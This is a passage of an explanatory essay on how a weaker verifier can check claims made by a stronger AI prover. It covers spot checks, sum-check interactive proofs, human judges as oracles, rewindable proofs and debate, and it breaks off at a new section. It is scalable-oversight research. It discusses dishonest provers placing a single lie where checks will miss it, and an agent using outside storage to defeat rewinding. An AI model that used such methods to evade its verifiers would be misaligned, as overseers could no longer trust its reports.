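The claim that a chess move is the best in its position has no known short certificate. Suppose the prover says the move wins after five more moves by each side. With about 30 legal moves at every turn, there are 30^10, or about 590 trillion, ways for play to continue. The prover must cover every reply the opponent could make, but needs only one good answer to each. That reduces the certificate to 30^5 lines of play, which is still about 24 million.

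Showing that a move is *best* can take even more. If the move only draws, the prover must also show that none of the other 29 moves wins. Refuting the claim is no easier in general, because a critic who proposes a better move must show that it is better. If the board can be any size, a short certificate for such claims would mean that every problem computers can solve in exponential time is in NP, which few researchers expect.

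Checking an answer can't be much easier than finding it when there are few candidates. In chess, a client who could check whether a move is best could find the best move by checking all 30 legal moves, so finding it takes at most 30 times as much work as checking it. Finding can be vastly harder than checking only when there are vastly many candidates, as with Sudoku grids or mathematical proofs.

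### Whether checking is easier than doing

Many people who hope to delegate work to AI rely on work being easier to check than to do. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, but checking that it works properly is quick. Christiano has defended a general version of this view, and Wentworth has argued against it.

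In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth argues that the intuition that checking is easier than solving comes from thinking about NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. He calls the claim less impressive when it is limited to those problems. His counterexample is computer programs that eventually stop. Anyone can write one, but no algorithm can determine whether any given program will stop.

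Christiano replied that the everyday evidence is better than this suggests. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit. A client who receives an incomprehensible program can send it back and ask for one that obviously stops. Wentworth answered that reviewers have an easy job only because nobody expects them to catch every mistake. He thinks almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one carried the death penalty. Christiano pointed out that nobody would feel competent to write papers either if making a mistake carried the same penalty.

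Their discussion of software security came closer to the real disagreement. Christiano accepted that it is very hard to tell whether a program has a security hole, because a defender has to look everywhere an attacker could have hidden one. But a correct claim that a hole is in a particular place is usually easy to check, and AI systems could make such claims about each other's work. He asked for an example of a hole that stays hard to recognise after someone points it out. He had looked at entries to a contest for malicious programs that look innocent, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once shown it.

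Wentworth thought this was weak evidence, because people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common. Christiano answered that people could look for holes that take an hour to recognise, then ten hours, then a hundred, and that anyone who claims to have found a hole can prove it by carrying out the attack.

Much of this dispute comes from the difference between "some part is faulty" and "no part is faulty". Christiano is right that a single look can confirm a flaw, but Wentworth is also right that it can't confirm there are none. A commenter described a client who tries to rule out flaws by fixing each problem the AI points out until the AI has nothing more to report. The client then still has to decide whether to believe that the program is fine. Another commenter compared the claim that a plan contains no hidden message to problems in coNP, because seeing the plan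 doesn't make the absence of a message easy to verify.

A checker as capable as the solver can ignore the evidence and solve the problem again, so checking is never harder than solving for that checker. Someone else objected that checking is therefore never harder for anyone, but this doesn't help a judge who faces a much stronger prover and could not have solved the problem at all.

Wentworth returned to the subject in 2024, arguing in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* that buyers often don't know what to look for. He thinks that researching almost any object in his house would reveal flaws he would gladly have paid to avoid. When he shops for a refrigerator, he can't write down what would make one the best for him. Query complexity doesn't address this problem, because it assumes that the rule *f* is already known. One commenter who looked into popular products usually found clever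 features instead. Even a buyer who misses many flaws in a refrigerator can also do much better by buying one than by trying to build one.

Wentworth's other example fits query complexity well. A hundred workers each make one part of an expensive product, and the product works only if every part does. When it fails at launch, a worker who made one connector can't tell from the failure whether that connector caused it, and finding the fault would be a large project.

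### How well a lie can hide

So far the client has wanted certainty. A client who accepts a small risk of error can check entries at random, which for some claims greatly reduces the number of questions needed.

Kayal and colleagues study a version of the task that suits this situation, in which the judge starts with an alleged copy of the whole record. The judge must accept the copy if it matches the real record, and reject it if the real record would give the opposite answer on the claim. If the two differ but give the same answer, the judge may do either. This never takes more looks than working out the answer from scratch, because the judge can follow the same plan and compare what they find with the copy.

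How many looks it takes depends on how few entries a liar must falsify. Suppose the engineer hands over a list of seven inspectors, alleges that five of them approved the design, and says that the majority decides. Three numbers describe how fragile this conclusion is:

- *Sensitivity* is the number of single entries that would overturn the conclusion if changed. Here it is 0, because taking away one approval leaves four out of seven.
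- *Block sensitivity* is the largest number of non-overlapping groups of entries such that changing every entry in any one group would overturn the conclusion. Removing any two approvals does so, and five approvals contain two separate pairs, so it is 2.
- *Fractional block sensitivity* allows the groups to overlap by giving each a weight. Here it is 2.5.

Call a group of entries *B* a *sensitive block* if changing all of them overturns the conclusion. For an alleged record *x*, the fractional block sensitivity, fbs, is the solution to a linear program, a problem of maximising or minimising a sum under linear constraints:

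maximise Σ_*B* *w_B*

subject to *w_B* ≥ 0 for every sensitive block *B*, and Σ_{*B* containing *i*} *w_B* ≤ 1 for every entry *i*.

In words, we assign each sensitive block a weight, making the total as large as possible while the weights of the blocks containing any one entry add up to at most 1. In the inspector example, there are ten possible pairs of alleged approvals. Each alleged approval belongs to four pairs, so every pair can have a weight of ¼, for a total of 2.5.

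Every linear program has a *dual*, a matching problem with the same solution. Here it gives weights to entries instead of blocks:

minimise Σ_*i* *t_i*

subject to *t_i* ≥ 0 for every entry *i*, and Σ_{*i* in *B*} *t_i* ≥ 1 for every sensitive block *B*.

The total weight on the entries must be as small as possible, while the weights in every sensitive block must add up to at least 1. The client can give each alleged approval a weight of ½ and each of the two refusals a weight of 0. Any pair of approvals then has a weight of 1, and the total is again 2.5. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the two problems as packing blocks together and hitting every block.

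The two sets of weights also give strategies for a judge who checks one entry and a liar who chooses which block to falsify. Dividing each *t_i* by the total gives the probability with which the judge should check entry *i*. The judge then has at least a 1/fbs chance of catching a lie in any set of lies large enough to change the conclusion. Dividing each *w_B* by the total gives the probability with which the liar should falsify block *B*, so that no single entry is false with probability above 1/fbs. Because the two totals are equal, neither side can do better with a single check. In the inspector example, the client should check one of the five alleged approvals at random, which gives a 2/5 chance of catching a lie.

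After *k* independent checks, the chance of having missed every lie is at most (1 − 1/fbs)^*k*, so 3 × fbs checks are always enough for a 95% chance of catching at least one. A better plan can't reduce this number by much, because Kayal and colleagues report that even the best randomised checker needs fbs checks, up to a constant factor.

### A thousand steps that must all be true

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and its conclusion needs all of them. Computer scientists call this weakest-link rule AND. Each step is a sensitive block by itself, so fbs is 1,000.

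A dishonest prover needs only one false step among the 1,000. If the judge picks *k* different steps at random, the chance of finding the false one is *k*/1,000. Checking 100 steps gives a 10% chance, and a 95% chance requires 950 checks, which is almost as much work as checking every step. A judge who didn't keep track of which steps they had checked, and so sometimes repeated one, would need 2,995 checks for the same 95% chance.

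Checking the steps in a clever order doesn't help either. If the prover puts the flaw in a random place, finding that one step is sound doesn't help the checker tell which of the others is flawed. Experienced referees know where honest mistakes usually occur, but a dishonest author can put the flaw somewhere else.

### A majority with room to spare

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a very different result. An AI agent doing social science research claims that a statistical assumption is justified, and everyone agrees to accept the claim if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. The agent lists the papers and says that two thirds of them are correct and support it.

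Suppose there are 900 papers and the agent lists 600 as supporters. If the claim is false, at most 450 papers really support it, so at least 150 of the 600 entries are lies. A judge who picks one alleged supporter at random has at least a 1/4 chance of picking a lie, and fbs is 4. The chance that eleven such checks all miss the lies is at most 0.75^11, or about 4.2%, so eleven checks give a better than 95% chance of catching the agent, while ten guarantee only 94.4%.

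A certificate for this claim would need 451 papers. Eleven random checks can replace it because the judge accepts a small chance of error. The number of checks doesn't grow with the size of the literature, so eleven would still be enough for nine million papers.

The number of questions needed depends on how far the alleged share of supporters, *p*, exceeds one half. If the claim is wrong, the agent must have falsely listed at least *p* − ½ of all the papers as supporters, so each check of an alleged supporter catches a lie with probability at least (*p* − ½)/*p*.

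| Alleged support | Chance that one check catches a lie | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/2 | 5 |
| 90% | 4/9 | 6 |
| 67% (two thirds) | 1/4 | 11 |
| 55% | 1/11 | 32 |
| 51% | 1/51 | 152 |

A liar's best strategy is to claim a narrow majority, because that takes the fewest lies. In Li and colleagues' extreme case, the agent claims that 50 of 99 papers support a conclusion. If even one of those 50 does not, there is no majority, so the judge must check all 50 to be certain.

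Li and colleagues conclude that people should be suspicious of an argument that depends on fuzzy human judgements and would fail if one of them changed. A judge could therefore require a comfortable margin and refuse to hear closer cases. But this would sacrifice completeness, because some true claims rest on a majority as narrow as 50 papers out of 99.

### Claims that allow spot checks

Spot checks work when making a false claim look true requires many lies, as with claims about comfortable majorities or averages. *Separating QMA from the QCMA Hierarchy via a Switching Lemma for Polynomials* (2026) defines a version of fractional block sensitivity that covers averages by weighting each block by how far changing it moves the result. If the engineer claims that every part passed inspection but the true pass rate is 90% or lower, at least a tenth of the entries are false, and the client has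 at least a 95% chance of finding one within 29 random checks.

Spot checks fail when a single fault makes the whole claim false, as with a mathematical proof or a claim that a schedule has no conflicts, a program has no security holes or a plan contains no hidden message. The client can sometimes settle for a weaker claim, such as that fewer than 1% of the parts are faulty. If that claim is false, about 300 random checks will usually expose it, however many parts there are. This is useful for buying light bulbs, but much less so for checking a bridge that would collapse if one bolt failed.

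Sometimes the engineer can change the bridge instead. Suppose it hangs from a chain of 100 links and falls if any one of them breaks. The client must check 95 links for a 95% chance of finding a single bad one. If the engineer redesigns the bridge to hang from 100 separate cables, any 80 of which can hold it, it will fall only if at least 21 are bad, and 13 random checks are enough for a 95% chance of finding one of them. Engineers add spare capacity so that structures survive faults, but it also makes an engineer's claim that a structure is safe easier to check.

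This works only if the engineer hands over the full list first and the client then chooses which entries to check. The client also has to read each entry correctly. If an entry is itself a claim that splits into further entries, the chance of reaching a lie shrinks with each level. Most importantly, checking cables doesn't test whether 80 of them can hold the bridge. That claim rests on a calculation in which every step has to be right, so the client has to read all of it unless someone can help them find any flaw.

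## Questioning one stronger reasoner

A client can sometimes check an engineer's arithmetic without reading all of it, because the values of a formula are connected to each other. If the engineer misstates the total of a long sum, the client can ask about values of the formula that the sum never used, and the engineer then has to lie about nearly all of them. By contrast, a random check would probably miss one false inspection record among 1,000, because that record affects no others.

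### A sum checked with two random numbers

Computer scientists call the basic method the *sum-check protocol*. For example, when *x* and *y* can each be 0 or 1, the formula *g*(*x*, *y*) = *x* + *y* + 2*xy* takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 4, which add up to 6. The prover claims that the total is 6, and the verifier wants to confirm this without adding up the values. Both work modulo 97, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 97.

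1. The verifier asks for the sum over both values of *y*, with *x* left open. The prover replies with *g*(*x*, 0) + *g*(*x*, 1) = 4*x* + 1. The verifier puts in 0 and 1, gets 1 and 5, and sees that they add up to 6.
2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 96, here 5, and puts it into the prover's line to get 4 × 5 + 1 = 21. The prover must now defend the claim that *g*(5, 0) + *g*(5, 1) = 21.
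3. The prover replies with *g*(5, *y*) = 11*y* + 5. Putting in 0 and 1 gives 5 and 16, which add up to 21.
4. The verifier picks a second random number, here 7, and gets 11 × 7 + 5 = 82. The claim is now that *g*(5, 7) = 82.
5. The verifier works out *g*(5, 7) = 5 + 7 + 2 × 5 × 7 = 82 from the formula, and accepts.

Suppose a dishonest prover claims that the total is 7. The true line, 4*x* + 1, would fail the check in step 1, so the prover sends a false one, such as 5*x* + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 7. At the random number 5, the false line gives 26 and the true one gives 21, so the prover has to justify 26, another false total. The prover sends the false line 16*y* + 5, which passes the check in step 3 because 5 + 21 = 26. But at 7 this line gives 117, which is 20 modulo 97, while the verifier's calculation gives 82.

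The prover escapes detection only if the verifier picks a number at which the false line and the true one agree. Two different lines cross at most once, so the chance of this is at most 1/97 in each round and at most 2/97, or about 2%, overall. These odds hold regardless of the prover's computing power, but the verifier must keep each random number secret until the prover has sent the line. A prover who knew in advance that the first number would be 5 could send 47*x* + 77, which passes the check in step 1 and also gives the true value, 21, at 5.

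With four values, the protocol takes more work than adding them up. But if *g* had 30 variables, the sum would have more than a billion terms, and the verifier would need only 30 rounds and one evaluation of *g*. The chance of accepting a false total is at most *nd*/*p* when *g* has *n* variables, each appearing to at most the power *d*, and the arithmetic is modulo a prime *p*. The verifier can make this chance as small as needed by choosing a larger prime.

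### What one prover can prove

Sum-check lets a prover show that a Sudoku puzzle has no solution, even without a certificate to hand over. The verifier first writes the puzzle's rules as a logical formula and turns the formula into arithmetic. "Not *x*" becomes 1 − *x*, "*x* and *y*" becomes *xy*, and "*x* or *y*" becomes 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*). With 1 for true and 0 for false, the resulting polynomial equals 1 for every solution and 0 for everything else. Its sum over all possible grids is the number of solutions, and the claim that there are none becomes the claim that this sum is 0. (The prime has to be larger than the number of grids, so that the count cannot wrap round to 0.)

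The verifier can then pick random numbers that have no meaning as truth values. For example, at 5 and 7, the polynomial for "or" gives 1 − (−4)(−6) = −23, which is 74 modulo 97.

Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan used this approach in 1989 to show that every problem in coNP has an interactive proof. Adi Shamir soon extended it to all of PSPACE, which includes questions about forced wins in games. In his proof, "for every reply" becomes a product, "there is a move" becomes an expression like the one for "or", and extra rounds keep the powers of the variables from growing too large. No interactive proof can go beyond PSPACE, because a computer with a polynomial amount of memory can work out the prover's best answers. The problems that have interactive proofs, called IP, are therefore exactly the problems in PSPACE, a theorem written **IP = PSPACE**. This means a verifier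 with modest resources can question a single reasoner of unlimited ability, without trusting its answers, and get the right verdict on any of these problems with only a tiny chance of error.

In these protocols, even an honest prover may have to add up exponentially many terms, which no real AI system could do. Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum avoided this problem in a paper subtitled "interactive proofs for muggles". They consider a calculation arranged in layers, where each number is computed from two numbers in the layer below. The prover claims a final result, and sum-check reduces this to a claim about the value, at a random point, of a polynomial that describes the layer below. The prover and verifier repeat this step for each layer until the claim concerns only the original data, which the verifier has.

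*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) summarises how much work this method takes. The prover's work is polynomial in the size of the calculation. The verifier's work grows with the length of the data and the number of layers, apart from logarithmic factors. If the engineer's load calculation had a billion steps in a thousand layers, the client's computer could check it with far less work than repeating it. The method saves the verifier no work on a calculation in which every step depends on the one before, because that has as many layers as steps. The calculation also needs a short, regular description, or the verifier would spend too long reading the description.

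Joe Kilian's 1992 protocol avoids the problem with layers by using cryptography. A prover can show that a certificate exists while sending only a short message, but the protocol is sound only against provers who can't break the cryptography, which is a strange thing to assume about a much stronger reasoner. Guan and colleagues also question whether relying on such assumptions is prudent now that AI is putting them under more scrutiny. They cite a proposed faster algorithm for the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, whose difficulty many cryptographic systems rely on. The algorithm depends on the AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis being correct.

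### When only the statement needs judging

Mathematicians who use a proof assistant such as Lean rarely need to question the prover. They write the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that every step follows the rules, however long the proof is.

In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI reports in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) that the proof had been formalized in Lean a day after the models found it. Lean can confirm that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a person who knows the subject has to read that statement and the definitions it uses to judge whether it is the conjecture mathematicians had in mind.

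Checking the theorem's statement is much less work than reading the proof, but it is easy to get wrong. Suppose the engineer gives the client a Lean proof that the bridge's capacity minus its load is at least zero, with both measured in whole tonnes. This doesn't show that the bridge can carry the load, because in Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so 50 − 80 = 0. The theorem is true of every bridge, including one that can carry 50 tonnes and has 80 tonnes on it. Lean would correctly accept the proof, and a client who didn't know this convention would have no reason to object.

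Interactive proofs could shorten the mechanical part further. In principle, someone who couldn't run Lean on the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof could use Kilian's protocol to check that a proof of the statement exists, but they would still have to read the statement.

### A question that no person can answer

So a single prover is enough when people make a few judgements at the start and everything afterwards is computation. But many tasks people want AI to do need human judgements throughout. For example, nobody can define a fair contract clause in Lean, so the verifier has to keep asking a person for judgements.

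Suppose a judge counts the faults in four passages of a contract. Two digits, *x* and *y*, label each passage, from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The judge would find 0, 1, 1 and 4 faults, the same values as before, and the prover again claims that they add up to 6. The first four steps of sum-check are the same. In the last step, the verifier needs the number of faults in passage (5, 7), but the contract has no such passage. The verifier could calculate *g*(5, 7) from a formula in the earlier example, but the judge has no formula for faults.

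The verifier could try to construct the missing value from the judge's answers. The simplest polynomial that matches the four answers has the value

*g*(5, 7) = 24 × *g*(0, 0) − 28 × *g*(0, 1) − 30 × *g*(1, 0) + 35 × *g*(1, 1) = 82.

This calculation uses all four answers, so the verifier has to ask about every passage and might as well add up the faults directly. The same is true of 1,000 passages or a million, because a random point gives nearly every answer a nonzero weight.

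A proof system *relativises* if it still works when the computation being checked consults a black-box oracle. IP = PSPACE does not relativise, because sum-check needs values that the oracle doesn't provide. In 2025 Geoffrey Irving and Simon Marshall of the UK AI Security Institute proposed, as a heuristic, that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety, because people can answer questions but nobody can write a person out as a circuit and evaluate it at points of a finite field. They would be glad to see someone find an exception. They also note that debate relativises, so adding a second, opposing prover restores the full power of PSPACE for any oracle.

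### Could a cleverer protocol work?

Sum-check's failure with a human judge doesn't show that every protocol would fail. *Are there interactive protocols for co-NP languages?* (Sipser and Fortnow, 1988) gave the first evidence of a deeper obstacle by constructing an oracle relative to which some problem in coNP has no interactive proof.

For example, suppose the oracle is an enormous list of inspection records, and the claim is that none of them reports a fault. The verifier has time to open only a tiny fraction of the records, but an honest prover can convince it when the claim is true. If one randomly chosen record is then changed to report a fault, a dishonest prover can still answer every question exactly as the honest one would have before the change, so the verifier can discover the fault only by opening that record. It will almost certainly not open it, and so will accept a false claim.

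Sipser and Fortnow then conjectured that some problems in coNP have no interactive proofs even without an oracle. Most proofs in complexity theory work with any oracle, so researchers had treated results like the one from 1988 as strong evidence about ordinary computation. In *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory*, Fortnow recounts how a 1989 paper he co-wrote disproved the conjecture. Chang, Chor and colleagues (1994) showed that some problems in coNP also lack interactive proofs when the oracle's answers are random, so the oracle doesn't have to be specially designed.

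*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that some computations that take *t* steps and query a random oracle can't be verified with a number of oracle queries that grows more slowly than *t*. This holds however many rounds of questions the verifier asks the prover. It also holds if the verifier only needs protection from dishonest provers with limited computing power, so cryptography can't help.

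Their proof uses a computation whose result depends on about *t* different answers from the oracle. Suppose a verdict on a contract depends on 1,000 human judgements, any one of which could reverse it, and the verifier asks the judge about 100 of them. If the prover lies about one judgement chosen at random, the verifier has a 90% chance of not asking about it. To keep up the lie, the prover runs the honest prover's program but supplies the false answer wherever the program uses that judgement. Barbara and colleagues use this to show that lying takes about as much computation as honesty, so limiting the prover's computing power doesn't protect the verifier.

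The paper also proves a version for claims that have a certificate. In this version, the prover can't convince the verifier with a message much shorter than *t*, even if the verifier makes far more than *t* oracle queries. So although a short conversation can replace a very long certificate in ordinary mathematics, it can't always do so when the certificate depends on an oracle.

The theorem rules out a protocol that works for every possible judge and every computation. With a human judge, a protocol could still succeed by relying on some regularity in the judge's answers or in how the computation uses them. People are not random oracles, and someone who finds one clause unfair will probably object to a similar clause too. Fortnow warns against drawing conclusions about ordinary computation from random oracles, because a computation can exploit the information in the oracle, and ordinary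 computation has nothing like it to exploit. That warning applies less here, since the verifier does consult something whose workings nobody can write down.

### Conclusions that survive some wrong answers

Chen and colleagues found two such regularities. The simpler one is a property of the computation, which they call *ε-robust* if its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. The prover can then get a false result only by falsifying more than that fraction of the answers, which is enough for random checks to detect.

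A comfortable majority among published papers is robust in this sense. Any group of lies that could change a robust result has to be large, so the fractional block sensitivity is at most about 1/ε. Chen and colleagues add a way to deal with the rest of the computation. An AI system might read 100,000 customer complaints, decide whether each one is about safety, and feed the results into a long statistical calculation. The verifier can't repeat the calculation, and a single false step in it could change the conclusion. So the verifier uses an interactive proof for the arithmetic and random checks for the human judgements.

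The simplest of their protocols runs as follows:

1. The prover carries out the whole computation and records every question it would put to the judge, with the answer.
2. The prover sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of this record. After that, it can't change any entry without the verifier noticing.
3. Using Kilian's protocol, the prover shows that the computation would ask exactly these questions and, given these answers, would reach the claimed result.
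4. The verifier picks entries at random. The prover reveals them, and the judge answers the same questions. The verifier rejects if any answer differs.

With ε = 0.05, a false conclusion about the complaints would require more than 5,000 false entries. Each random check has more than a 5% chance of finding one, so the chance that 90 checks all miss is below 0.95^90, or about 1%. The judge reads 90 complaints instead of 100,000, and 90 would still be enough for a hundred million. Chen and colleagues use 2/ε checks, or 40 here, which leaves about a 13% chance of missing every false entry. Running the protocol several times reduces that chance.

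They also give a version without cryptography, which is sound against provers with unlimited computing power. It needs about 1/ε human judgements, multiplied by a factor for the certainty required. The number is multiplied by another factor if some questions depend on the answers to earlier ones, as when the judge's verdict on one complaint determines which complaint the AI looks at next. The prover has to send a checksum of each batch of answers at the start, because otherwise it could choose among several slightly different records as the conversation went on.

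This version saves human effort but may not save much computation. One part of the verifier's work grows with ε times the number of judgements times the depth of the calculation. If ε stays at 0.05, doubling the number of complaints roughly doubles that part of the work. The cryptographic version avoids this growth, but the verifier then has to trust that the prover can't break the cryptography.

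### One question at a very strange place

The other regularity concerns the oracle. If a low-degree polynomial describes all of the oracle's answers, the verifier needs only one oracle query, no matter how many queries the computation makes or how fragile its result is.

The prover fits one polynomial, *G*, through all the questions and another, *F*, through the answers. *G*(1) is the first question in numerical form, *G*(2) is the second, and so on. After the prover has committed to both polynomials, the verifier picks a random point *u*, asks the prover for *G*(*u*) and *F*(*u*), and then asks the oracle *G*(*u*). If any recorded answer is false, *F* differs from the true polynomial at nearly every point, as in sum-check, because two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points. The oracle's answer will therefore almost certainly differ from *F*(*u*).

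Fortnow had similarly shown that IP = PSPACE holds again if the verifier can consult an algebraic extension of the oracle, which also answers at these extra points. Chen and colleagues also assume that the oracle answers at every point of the field. A person would face the same problem here as with passage (5, 7). *G*(*u*) is a numerical blend of every question in the computation, including whether one clause is fair and whether another is clear, so nobody can have an opinion about it.

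Databases are more promising. Chen and colleagues note that any table of facts, perhaps even a copy of the web, has a low-degree extension. Someone trustworthy would have to prepare the extension, because computing its value at a random point normally requires the whole table. That could be worthwhile if many people used it to check many claims, but they could only verify that a claim agrees with the database.

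Developers might try to avoid this problem by training a neural network to predict the judge's decisions. The network would be an ordinary computation, so a verifier could use interactive proofs without an oracle. But the proof would only show that the network predicts the judge would approve the contract. If a much stronger reasoner had found a clause that the judge would reject but the network predicts the judge would accept, the verifier would still accept the proof.

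### Which human judgements are robust?

Chen and colleagues think it is natural to expect robustness when the oracle is a person, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that changes with a few of their answers isn't very meaningful. They suggest that redundancy could make many more tasks robust, such as rephrasing each question or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

This is convincing for conclusions that depend on the balance of many judgements, like the one about the complaints. It is much less convincing for the paper's opening example, a long legal contract in which every passage must be right. If one passage in 1,000 is bad, the prover needs to falsify only one answer in 1,000.

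Asking more people makes this worse. If nine people judge each passage, the prover needs five false answers out of 9,000 to hide the bad one, which is a smaller fraction than before. However many people the verifier asks, the prover only needs to falsify just over half of the answers about one passage, or about one in 2,000 of all the answers. Finding such a lie with 95% probability takes about 6,000 random checks, while asking one person about every passage would take 1,000. A majority vote protects against mistakes scattered at random, but not against a prover that concentrates its false answers on one passage.

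Guan and colleagues open with a similar task, in which an AI system reads hundreds of pages of records to find which laws a company has broken. One email might be enough to prove a violation, so the system could change the result by lying about that email alone, and random checks would probably miss the lie.

Even when a task is robust, the verifier has to know ε to decide how many checks to make. For a majority vote, ε is determined by the size of the true majority, which the verifier doesn't know in advance. For most other tasks, someone would have to analyse the computation and show that no small set of wrong answers could change its result. Chen and colleagues leave finding realistic tasks that meet the condition to future work.

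An even larger assumption is that the verifier knows which computation the prover should carry out. The client must have a complete description of how to get from human judgements to the conclusion, and lack only the time to follow it. This holds for the complaints, where people can write down the statistical procedure in advance, but not for an engineer with a new kind of bridge and a way of reasoning that the client has never seen. The engineer could write out the reasoning as a procedure, but the client would then have to judge whether following it shows that the bridge is safe. This takes the same kind of judgement as reading the formal statement in Lean, and is possibly much harder. Chen and colleagues leave open the case where the verifier has no description of the task.

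### Questioning an AI that can't remember the last question

Someone who controls the computer running an AI system can save its state, ask a question, and then restore the saved state, so that the system doesn't remember the question. Guan and colleagues use this in their *rewindable interactive proofs*, published in October 2026. Their protocol applies to the same kind of robust computation as Chen and colleagues' protocol, but doesn't need cryptography.

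Suppose the AI has finished its computation and holds a record of 100,000 answers. If the verifier asks for entry 12 and then entry 700, a dishonest system could choose its second answer to fit the first. So the verifier saves the system's state before asking anything, asks for entry 12, restores the saved state, and then asks for entry 700. The restored system retains no trace of the first question, so its answers are the same as if it had written down the whole record in advance, and the verifier never has to receive that record. Guan and colleagues prove that rewinding one system in this way is as powerful as questioning several that can't communicate.

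The prover encodes its record and the intermediate steps of the calculation so that the verifier can check the calculation by reading a few symbols. The verifier then samples some of the recorded judgements and compares them with the judge's answers. With ε = 0.05, one run takes 36 human judgements, and the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/3, even if the prover has unlimited computing power. Four runs reduce this bound to about 1.2%. Once the verifier has prepared for a given computation, its work depends mainly on the length of the input and output and on 1/ε. The honest prover's work grows in proportion to the size of the computation.

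Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on images of handwritten digits, with a small neural network in place of the human judge. The network predicted the digit from six bright pixels in an image and was right about 59% of the time. The computation ran the network on many random sets of six pixels from one image and checked whether more than half of the predictions matched a proposed digit.

| Guesses in the computation | Guesses the verifier checked (median) | Verifier's time compared with counting all the guesses |
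|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 6,976 times as long |
| 65,536 | 76 | 46 times as long |
| about 1 million | 76 | 4 times as long |
| about 67 million | 80 | 0.12 times as long |

The number of checks barely changed with size, because the typical robustness stayed at about 0.3. These checks were enough to keep the chance of accepting a false result below one in a trillion. The verifier needed less computing time than a direct count only above about seven million guesses, but this comparison favours the direct count because the network's guesses were already stored in a table. If every guess had required a person, 76 judgements instead of 256 would already have been much less work. The prover took about 60 times as long as a direct count in the larger tests.

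The experiment shows that the protocol runs and how much work it takes, but the task was easy. Guan and colleagues chose 50 images on which the votes were clear enough to make the computation robust. They could calculate ε exactly because they had all the guesses, which a real verifier would not have. They also acknowledge that a verifier could have estimated the majority without a prover by sampling about as many guesses. The protocol is useful only when a computation does something more complicated with the answers than take a majority, and they did not test one.

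Rewinding also has to erase everything the system could use to remember. Guan and colleagues stress that their guarantee fails if a dishonest prover has storage outside the saved state. A model that only answers questions on a computer the verifier controls can be run without such storage. But an AI agent with access to files, a web browser or other agents could write down the first question before the verifier restores its state, then read the note when the second question arrives.

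## Letting a second reasoner choose the questions

A few random checks will probably miss a single false step in a long load calculation. But a second engineer who has gone through the same calculation could point out the false step, so the client would need to check only that one. The client doesn't have to trust the second engineer, because a sound step will still pass the check even if the engineer objects to it.

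Debate is based on this idea. Irving and colleagues describe a game in which two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person reads the exchange and picks the winner. Only one side can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The two may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one.

### One line of play

The certificate for the earlier chess claim, that a move wins after five more moves by each side, needed about 24 million lines of play. In a debate, the judge needs to see only one line and know the rules. Alice makes the claim and Bob plays against her, choosing the replies he thinks are best. After ten moves, the judge checks whether she has won. If her claim is true, she can win in time whatever Bob plays, and if it is false, Bob can prevent that.

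Irving and colleagues think of ordinary arguments as the same kind of tree, with every objection and reply as a branch. A debate follows only one branch, so it needs rules that would seem harsh in a debate between people. A debater who drops a challenged claim and switches to a new one loses. A debater who makes several good points and one misleading one also loses if the opponent exposes the misleading point. Irving and colleagues admit that a judge may find this unintuitive and want to side with whoever made the most convincing point.

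Longer debates can settle harder questions. A polynomial-time judge can answer questions in P unaided, and questions in NP if Alice supplies a certificate. If Bob may reply, the judge can also test a claim such as "some design within this budget stands under every arrangement of people". Alice proposes a design, and Bob looks for an arrangement that makes it collapse. Irving and colleagues proved that debate can settle every question in PSPACE if both sides play perfectly and the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question.

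### Halving a long computation

PSPACE includes computations with exponentially many steps. A debate can settle these in far fewer rounds by repeatedly cutting the disagreement in half. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are 19 primes below 64, when there are really 18.

1. Alice says that 11 of them are below 32 and 8 are from 32 to 63. The judge checks that these add up to 19. Bob knows that the upper range has only 7, so he objects to it.
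2. Alice says there are 4 from 32 to 47 and 4 from 48 to 63. Bob objects to the upper range.
3. Alice says there are 2 from 48 to 55 and 2 from 56 to 63. Bob objects to the lower range.
4. Alice says there is 1 from 48 to 51 and 1 from 52 to 55. Bob objects to the lower range.
5. Alice says there is 1 from 48 to 49 and none from 50 to 51. Bob objects to the lower range.
6. Alice says that 48 is not prime and 49 is. Bob objects to 49, and the judge sees that 49 = 7 × 7.

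Alice could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but a wrong total always means that at least one of the two halves is wrong. If her total had been right, she could have given the true count for every range, and Bob's objections would have led to a number that she had classified correctly. Checking her count of the primes among the first 2^60 numbers, about a billion billion, would take 60 rounds, some addition and a check of one number.

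The same method works for any computation with limited memory. Alice says what the memory contained halfway through, and Bob says which half has the mistake. They repeat this on that half until one step is left, which the judge checks. A computation of a billion steps takes 30 rounds. A computer with *S* bits of memory has about 2^*S* possible states, so after that many steps it must have stopped or started repeating itself. About *S* rounds are therefore always enough. If *S* is polynomial, so are the number of rounds and the length of each statement.

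Halving also works when some of the steps are human judgements. Unlike sum-check, it never requires a judgement about a passage that doesn't exist, because the step Alice and Bob end up disputing is always a real step in the computation. If that step is a judgement about whether a clause is fair, the verifier asks the judge, so the argument holds for any oracle.

### Naming one wrong gate

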